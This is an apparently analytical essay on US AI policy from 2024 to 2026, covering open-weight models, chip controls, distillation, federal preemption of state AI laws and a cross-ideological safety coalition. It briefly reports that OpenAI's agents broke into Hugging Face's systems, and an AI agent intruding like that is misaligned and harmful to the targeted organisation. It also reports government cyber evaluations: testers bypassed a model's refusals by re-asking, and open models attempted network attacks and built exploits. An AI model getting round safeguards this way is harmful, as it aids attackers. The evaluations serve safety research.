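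Security hawks added the argument that open models could help China. In May 2024 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, joined members of both parties in proposing the ENFORCE Act, which would have made it easier for the Commerce Department to restrict exports of AI models, including open ones. That November Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on one of Meta's Llama models.

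Zuckerberg had already argued in July 2024 that Chinese spies could steal closed models anyway, since a model fits on a thumb drive, and that secrecy would mainly deprive universities and small companies of access. Catastrophic-risk reformers worried instead that nobody can recall published weights. The Biden administration restricted very little. Its review that summer recommended monitoring open models, and its last export rule, in January 2025, covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones.

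Hawks and Zuckerberg disagreed about whether secrecy would work, but both assumed that the models worth copying were American.

### What R1 showed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that let anyone use and alter it. The company started with V3, a model it had trained mostly by predicting text and published in December. It then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for working through mathematics and coding problems to a correct answer. OpenAI had introduced this kind of reasoning model with o1 the previous autumn but hid most of the reasoning from users, while R1 displayed it. According to *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent in a day.

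Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's statement that training had cost about $6 million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted the figure but pointed out that it covered one training run, not the research behind it. He also cited press reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion.

He also argued that the saving was ordinary. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was weaker than the American models of a year earlier, by an amount that should have halved the cost again, so an eightfold saving was on trend. He put the cost of Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it had cost $48 million, DeepSeek's $6 million would have fit the trend exactly. The fourfold rate was a competitor's guess, but the claimed saving does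 look less astonishing when one compares the cost of one training run with that of another.

R1 also affected businesses less than it affected share prices. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the chip analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they are contrasting R1 with two Chinese open models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which they think can do much of the coding work that companies pay Anthropic for.

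### Three conclusions from one release

Some people concluded that chip export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently than Americans did, and that the United States should therefore try to outrun China through investment and light regulation.

Amodei concluded that the controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He reasoned that companies use efficiency gains to train better models, so if each chip can now do more, it matters more who has millions of them.

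These two readings depend on how good DeepSeek's models would have been with unlimited chips, which nobody could tell from R1. DeepSeek had also bought some of its chips legally before the rules tightened, so the release was a poor test of the controls as they stood in 2025.

The third conclusion was that the United States needed open models of its own. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and, because it was open, "a profound gift to the world". When a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing model weights, he replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new open-source strategy wasn't the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025).

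Senator Josh Hawley wanted to cut China off. "America cannot afford to empower our greatest adversary," he said in his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). His bill, which has not become law, would have banned AI technology imports from China and exports to it, along with joint research and investment. Ben Brooks, a Harvard researcher who had worked for the open-model company Stability AI, told TechInformed (2025) that it "would actually kill open-source". People in China can download any model an American publishes openly, so a strict export ban could make publishing one illegal.

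### Changes of view and changes of reason

Altman is the clearest case of someone who changed his view. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek only partly explained the change. Customers also wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI's shrinking lead made it harder to justify keeping everything closed.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, it retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. This was close to the kind of test reformers had asked for. OpenAI still kept its best work closed. GPT-5, which it released two days later without the weights, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while gpt-oss-120b scores about 141. An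 open model that the Chinese company Alibaba published eleven days before gpt-oss scores about 146, although the margins of error overlap.

Zuckerberg moved in the other direction. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source as AI approached superintelligence. In April 2026 the company replaced its open Llama models with Muse Spark, whose weights it kept private. In August it published the weights of another model (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026), and Zuckerberg urged the government to lower barriers for open models. He now defends openness as a choice to make model by model, a weaker position than he held in 2024.

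The federal government's reasons for leaving open models unrestricted changed more than its policy did. Biden's officials had left them alone because they saw too little evidence to justify restrictions. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because companies and universities worldwide might adopt them as standards. It called for leading American open models "founded on American values" and proposed giving researchers and start-ups better access to computing power. Developers would still decide what to publish. The plan also directed officials to check Chinese models for Communist Party censorship.

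Moolenaar's case is similar. In 2024 he proposed a power to restrict model exports. In November 2026 he and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, published a report in which they lamented the lack of American open models able to match Chinese ones on price and performance. A hawk can consistently want to restrict the most dangerous American models and promote the rest, but DeepSeek had given Moolenaar a reason to promote them that he lacked in 2024. By September 2026, Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

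Hawley's main worry shifted from fraud and harassment to China, but he wanted restrictions in both cases. Open-source libertarians also kept their position. Besides their older case against monopoly, they could now argue to the hawks that if Americans stopped publishing models, the rest of the world would build on Chinese ones.

As a result, hawks, accelerationists and open-source libertarians all support American open models. I think the hawks are the least reliable members of this alliance, because their support depends on China's success with open models. It could fade if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights or if an American open model turned out to help China's army, while neither event would undermine the libertarians' reasons.

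### How far open models lag

How much this matters depends partly on how close open models are to the best closed ones. Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months since a closed model reached the same level.

| Measure | Models or period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
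| AISI, cyber | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the year and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it wins in only 5 per cent of the resampled comparisons. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would lengthen to six months. Epoch AI adds that its figure may understate the true gap, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a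 factor of two. A weakness of its private tests is that outside hosting companies may run the open models badly.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released less than seven months earlier on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models were also cheaper. A long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

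The gap AISI measured narrowed while Epoch AI's general one widened by a month, so the figures don't show a single trend. AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, suggests that they hadn't by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the same 32-step attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, on a network with nobody defending it.

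The camps draw different lessons from China's lag of several months. David Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, accepts a similar number in *China's AI runs on American chips*, but argues that China keeps up only with American help, so the United States has more room to slow down than Sacks implies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well. He has a commercial interest in this view, as a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the results on long attacks fit his description.

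AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, a few months in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. That helps only if people act in time. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had shown that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### Distillation and restrictions on Chinese models

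Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a common and often legitimate technique. DeepSeek used R1 in this way to improve small versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. American companies object when rivals use false accounts to collect outputs in bulk. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 24,000 such accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with its Claude models, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). OpenAI told Moolenaar's committee that people at DeepSeek had found ways around its access limits. The number of messages is evidence of an organised effort, but it doesn't measure how much the Chinese models gained.

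Anthropic continued to support export controls, but these complaints changed its reasons. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on distillation and credited DeepSeek's talented engineers. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company was asking for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

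Distillation also weakens the hawks' old argument for secrecy, since the companies that complain about it had kept their weights closed. Zuckerberg had predicted that closed models would leak through theft, but their abilities could also be copied through customer accounts. Reformers have a separate reason to care, because a copy may inherit a model's abilities without its safeguards.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would penalise foreign companies that distil American models without permission. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports it because a longer lead would give American developers more time to make their models safe. This argument gives reformers a reason to support a measure that hawks favour. However, a law against copying doesn't require companies to use the extra time for safety.

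Officials have been more cautious about restricting the Chinese models that Americans already use. The Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek from civilian federal systems. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would require a licence to deal with them. Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived the idea, but officials were leaning towards purchasing limits and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays Axios reporting. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had still not listed any of these companies over distillation. China has threatened countermeasures if any are listed.

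Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Garbarino and Moolenaar want to go further and ban the models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The administration has discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to three people cited in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. Officials hoped this would discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing.

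Airbnb, one of the companies the rule would cover, answered that it runs a few Chinese open models only through approved American providers. Unlike using a Chinese company's own website, this keeps customers' data out of China. It doesn't rule out hidden flaws in the models, which hawks also fear.

Restrictions like these would strain the alliance for American open models. The start-up Anysphere built the main model behind its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Open-source libertarians want developers to be free to do this, while hawks see it as the dependence that American open models are supposed to prevent.

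### Where catastrophic-risk reformers stand

Reformers have changed their view less than any other camp except the libertarians. Few of them ask for a general ban on open weights. AISI lists benefits of open weights, including privacy, lower cost and safety research that requires access to the weights. Its recommendations, like the licensing proposals of 2023, concern models with dangerous abilities. It favours combining safer training, audits and access controls.

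The dispute is over where to stop releasing weights openly. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, points out that his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly excludes open ones.

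DeepSeek weakened the reformers' remedy. An American or Californian rule can bind Meta and OpenAI, but the strongest open models in 2026 came mostly from China. The joint test of Kimi K3 by British and American institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The institutes published this on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights, and neither had the power to delay the release.

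## The defence of state AI laws against federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, state laws made up most of the AI regulation that American companies faced, because Congress had passed so little. That spring, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main budget bill. The House passed the bill in May, before most opponents of the ban had noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

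### From the budget bill to a vote of 99 to 1

The Senate considered the bill under a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes clauses that have little to do with the federal budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants. The bill provided only $500 million of new money, but opponents warned that states regulating AI might also lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, Axios reported. This gave senators with little interest in AI a reason to worry about the ban.

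Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, was the loudest Republican critic of the proposed ban on state AI laws. On 29 June she and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, including those on children and on people's likenesses. Campaigners quickly pointed out that a state law would lose its exemption if it burdened AI too heavily. Steve Bannon and others complained to her office, and within a day she abandoned the deal. She then joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing to remove the ban altogether.

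The Senate voted 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove his own clause. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group, told Woolf that everyone had realised the votes weren't there. If all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus wanted the ban removed, they needed four Republicans for a majority. Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had all rebelled, so as few as 51 senators may have wanted the ban removed.

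### What the opponents wanted to protect

Opponents ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, and they included more than 100 groups that campaign for consumers and children. The table lists some of the opponents and what each stood to lose.

| Opponent | What they wanted to protect |
|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Tennessee's protections for children and artists |
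| Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas | A law on AI and children that Texas had just passed |
| Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors | The states' power to protect their citizens |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | States' rights |
| Maria Cantwell | State laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars |
| Unions | State rules on surveillance and automated decisions at work |
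| Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power | Limits on large technology companies |
| Catastrophic-risk reformers | Frontier AI bills then before California and New York |
| Steve Bannon | Some check on "tech bros" |

These opponents would respond differently to a compromise. A federal law on children and AI might satisfy Paxton, who told Woolf that she wanted Texas to keep its light touch on regulation, but not Greene, who objected to Washington overriding the states at all. Cantwell wanted Congress to write a national framework next. The moratorium gave none of them anything in return, so they could oppose it without yet finding out how far they disagreed.

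### After the win

By September, Cruz was arguing that his idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). In November, Republicans circulated new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump urged them to put it in the annual defence bill or pass it separately.

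Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) names the Republicans who resisted preemption. In the House, Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy called the plan federal overreach, and Blackburn and Hawley opposed it in the Senate. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill wasn't the best place for the plan.

The alliance held together after its victory in July, but this second fight was easier because preemption needed 60 votes in the Senate outside the budget procedure. Without Blackburn and Hawley, the other 51 Republicans would have needed nine Democrats. The populist right was therefore probably less important to the result than it had been in July.

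On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also revived the threat to withhold broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous". This time the threat applied to funds left over once states have paid for their networks.

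An order like this directs federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made that point within days. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is much friendlier to the industry, also said that Congress ultimately has authority over preemption.

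The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but much of the other federal work moved slowly. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify onerous state laws and still hadn't finished in May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

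In Colorado the administration got much of what it wanted without a court ruling. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 act, which regulated AI used in important decisions about people. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement that relies mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's objection that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original act in 2025, so the lawsuits may only have added to existing pressure for a rewrite.

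### After a loss in Utah

In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, proposed a frontier AI bill, HB 286. It would have required safety plans and incident reports similar to those under California's SB 53, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. Developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and might attract children would also have had to publish a plan to protect children. The bill addressed the concerns of both reformers and parents, and it cleared a House committee without dissent.

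On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June Fiefia joined 203 state lawmakers from 42 states in signing a letter against a new federal freeze, and that a week later he beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. He also leads a national task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Democrat from Vermont, and plans to bring his bill back in 2027.

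Opposing the White House evidently didn't end Fiefia's career, though many things besides AI can decide a primary. His work with Priestley is some evidence that state lawmakers of different parties can continue to cooperate after a defeat. It is weaker evidence about the national alliance, whose members had stopped a federal ban on state AI laws but couldn't get Utah's senators to pass a bill.

### The case for one national rule

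Supporters of preemption argue that 50 sets of rules would slow a technology whose products cross state lines from the first day. At a debate on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of online safety laws that require a company to check users' ages while limiting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. He expects inconsistent rules to hurt small businesses most and drive some services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

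Reason also raises concerns about start-ups that can't afford the lawyers to follow dozens of laws. Libertarians made the same argument against a single federal licence in 2023, and 50 different sets of rules could multiply the cost.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster. If faster adoption brought in only half as much, the total would fall to about $320 billion. The estimate and its assumptions about adoption and productivity are all CCIA's own, with no independent source. The estimate also leaves out what people gain from state laws, such as less fraud or safer chatbots.

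Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company needs to track all the bills, but it has to comply only with the laws that apply to it.

The argument for a national rule is strongest for catastrophic risk. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers every state, wherever its developer is based, and the developer can't sensibly run a different safety test for each state. Fiefia accepted part of this argument in the December debate. He said states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

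### A separate deal for children and artists

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA welcomed it, while EPIC called it "light on protection". The framework had no legal force, and the administration still needed votes from lawmakers who had opposed the moratorium.

In June the White House offered a trade. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and, in return, pass a national age-verification requirement, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act. The Kids Online Safety Act would make platforms protect minors from certain harms, and the NO FAKES Act would let people control digital copies of their voice and likeness. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reports that Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

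Blackburn's change of side was consistent with her reasons for opposing preemption in 2025. She had said then that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed federal ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act. The White House was now offering protection for both groups she had defended, children and artists.

Free speech groups objected. They have long argued that rules like these lead websites to remove lawful material and collect identity documents from adults, and they saw the trade as a combination of two bad policies. Congress had not enacted the package by December, so it is unknown how many of Blackburn's former allies would have followed her.

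### A separate deal for catastrophic-risk reformers

Meanwhile, House members were working on another deal. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, partly because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried her. On 4 June the two representatives published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

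For three years, the draft would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the federal audit and transparency rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

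Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would have overridden laws including a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, told Gizmodo that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The group also published polls in which 56 per cent of Obernolte's constituents and 63 per cent of Trahan's opposed weakening state AI laws. The question about Obernolte referred to "efforts to weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk, wording that probably increased the opposition.

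Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Neither the unions nor the administration wanted the compromise the sponsors had offered.

Obernolte and Trahan revised the safety provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill sets duties at three levels:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks before or when releasing it.
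- A developer that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must follow a published safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also give a federally licensed verifier continuing access to its records.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time.

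Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much narrower than the June freeze. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic harm: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The section would therefore override New York's deadline for reporting incidents, but not a state law against chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves.

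The section has no end date, however, and doesn't define "new", although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the section's targets. The section on incidents covers any AI model, not only frontier ones. Read literally, it could stop a state from requiring incident reports from developers too small to fall under the federal rules.

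### Who accepted the bargain

Many reformers welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he wanted some flaws fixed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-friendly right, liked its focus on a few companies. Encode had sponsored SB 53, one of the laws the bill would override, but its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "very much a step in the right direction" while warning that important issues remained. These comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

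Even some supporters worried about the transition from state to federal rules. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their safety plans, but Section 9 contains no similar delay, so California might be unable to enforce its rule for months before the federal one applied.

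Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards and had opposed the moratorium, was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Reformers therefore disagreed about how much state authority to give up in return for federal audits.

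By the summer of 2026 the opponents of the moratorium were dividing according to their original reasons for opposing it. Blackburn was drafting a trade that offered protections for children and artists, many reformers were bargaining over audits, and unions and consumer groups were fighting the override. The opposition looks like several coalitions that had joined for one vote. They could still unite against a proposal that took away state laws and offered nothing in return, as the defence bill fight had shown, but an offer that satisfied one group often gave the others little.

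State lawmakers come closest to a durable coalition because they shared an interest in keeping their own powers, which a federal child-safety law could not replace. The 203 who signed the June letter opposed the freeze even though the draft contained new federal safety rules. Fiefia is willing to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, which suggests that some lawmakers might still accept a narrow override.

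### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would turn Section 9(b) into floor preemption, so that the federal act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. The change would answer many of the objections from unions, consumer groups and states, and reformers would keep the federal audits.

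A national minimum would give the industry much less, because companies might still face different state rules above it, and Schruers wants a standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. Courts might also have to decide what counts as more protective. A state could require more frequent audits but less public disclosure than federal law, and people who care about different dangers would disagree about which law was stronger. Butler proposed in the December debate that Congress match the best state protections and let the ordinary rules on conflicts between state and federal law settle the rest.

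The rewrite also strained the partnership behind the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

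By the start of December, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules, and Trahan had not released the full text of her rewrite. The existing bill will expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control the House and hold 56 Senate seats, so a floor bill would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

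## Parents, unions and churches alongside extinction-risk advocates, 2025 to 2026

In June 2026, the White House offered laws for children and artists in exchange for a freeze on state AI rules. Many of the people it hoped to satisfy had already allied with extinction-risk advocates. In March, groups representing parents, actors, teachers and evangelical Christians had joined a campaign run by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Some progressive groups had worked with catastrophic-risk reformers earlier. Demand Progress (2025) led more than 140 groups against the federal moratorium on state AI laws and ran part of that campaign with Encode.

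### From a statement to a declaration

In October 2025 the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The ban was the statement's only demand, so a union or parents' group that signed it got no call for rules on chatbots, wages or deepfakes in return.

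The Future of Life Institute then invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans and kept the guest list secret, including from those invited. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge report carried by the Institute for Family Studies. The Verge dates the meeting to early January, but the organisers' page, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives 26 to 28 January.

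The organisers deliberately left out leading industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, as the institute's Emilia Javorsky explained in Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Musk had donated to the institute before he founded his own AI company.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, asked the guests to agree on a declaration by the end of the meeting. He told them that the industry was running a "race to replace". According to Richardson in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre applied the phrase to chatbots that substitute for intimacy, to AI that substitutes for workers and to superintelligence, which he called a race for power. Parents, trade unionists and pause advocates could each recognise their own fear in this.

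The institute released the declaration on 4 March 2026. It contains 33 principles, the number given in the official announcement (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*), although an AFP report on TAG24, *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, gives 34. More than 40 organisations supported the declaration at first. Its website (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026) later listed 313 organisations and 908 individuals, including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division.

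The agreement is a little weaker than these numbers suggest. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and the institute alone signs the preamble about the race to replace humans.

### What each side brought

Parents can add accounts of harm that has already happened to extinction-risk advocates' warnings about the future. Megan Garcia's son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, and she now campaigns for federal protection for children. Unions and churches bring members who already trust them. Participants at the New Orleans meeting called religious communities essential partners for this reason, though many felt unprepared to deal with AI.

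The institute brought money and technical knowledge. It has more than 35 full-time staff and planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It also does work that has little to do with extinction. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, directed state agencies to work with the institute on a form for reporting harm from AI companions and on training for crisis counsellors.

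Aguirre argues that the alliance is more than an exchange of favours, because the same companies and the same haste cause all the harms. He told Hardin that the companies had already "harmed children and ruined lives" and were about to eliminate jobs and concentrate power. That gives the allies good reason to blame the same companies, but it doesn't give them a shared remedy. A company could keep children off its companion chatbots and go on building superintelligence, or stop training larger models and go on selling the chatbots it has.

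Bernie Sanders has combined these fears in his case against the AI industry. In December 2025 he spoke mostly about work. "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" he asked, as quoted in Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. In the same interview, according to Inquisitr's *Bernie Sanders On AI*, he worried about children who spend their days getting emotional support from a machine. By September 2026 he was comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons. The alliance may have influenced him, but the summer's news may have too, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

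### Whose demands are in the text

The table sorts the 33 principles by who gains most from them. Some could go in another row, since unions also care about human control and churches also care about children.

| Who gains most | Principles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pause advocates and catastrophic-risk reformers | Human control (two principles); no race to superintelligence; an off-switch; no systems that copy or improve themselves; outside review before development; no irreversible loss of future options | 7 |
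| Populists and unions | No monopolies; shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions; AI that solves real problems; democratic support for major changes; no regulatory capture | 6 |
| Parents | No emotional exploitation of children; protection of healthy development; tests of chatbots for suicide risk; no addictive design | 4 |
| Churches and social conservatives | Protection of family and faith communities; no legal personhood for AI; no enfeebling of users | 3 |
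| Privacy and free-speech advocates | Freedom of speech, worship and association; control over personal data; no exploitation of emotional data | 3 |
| People whom AI might deceive | Labels on AI-generated content; chatbots that identify themselves as machines | 2 |
| Several camps at once | Honest claims about capabilities; trustworthy systems; three principles on liability; independent standards; explanations of failures; professional duties | 8 |

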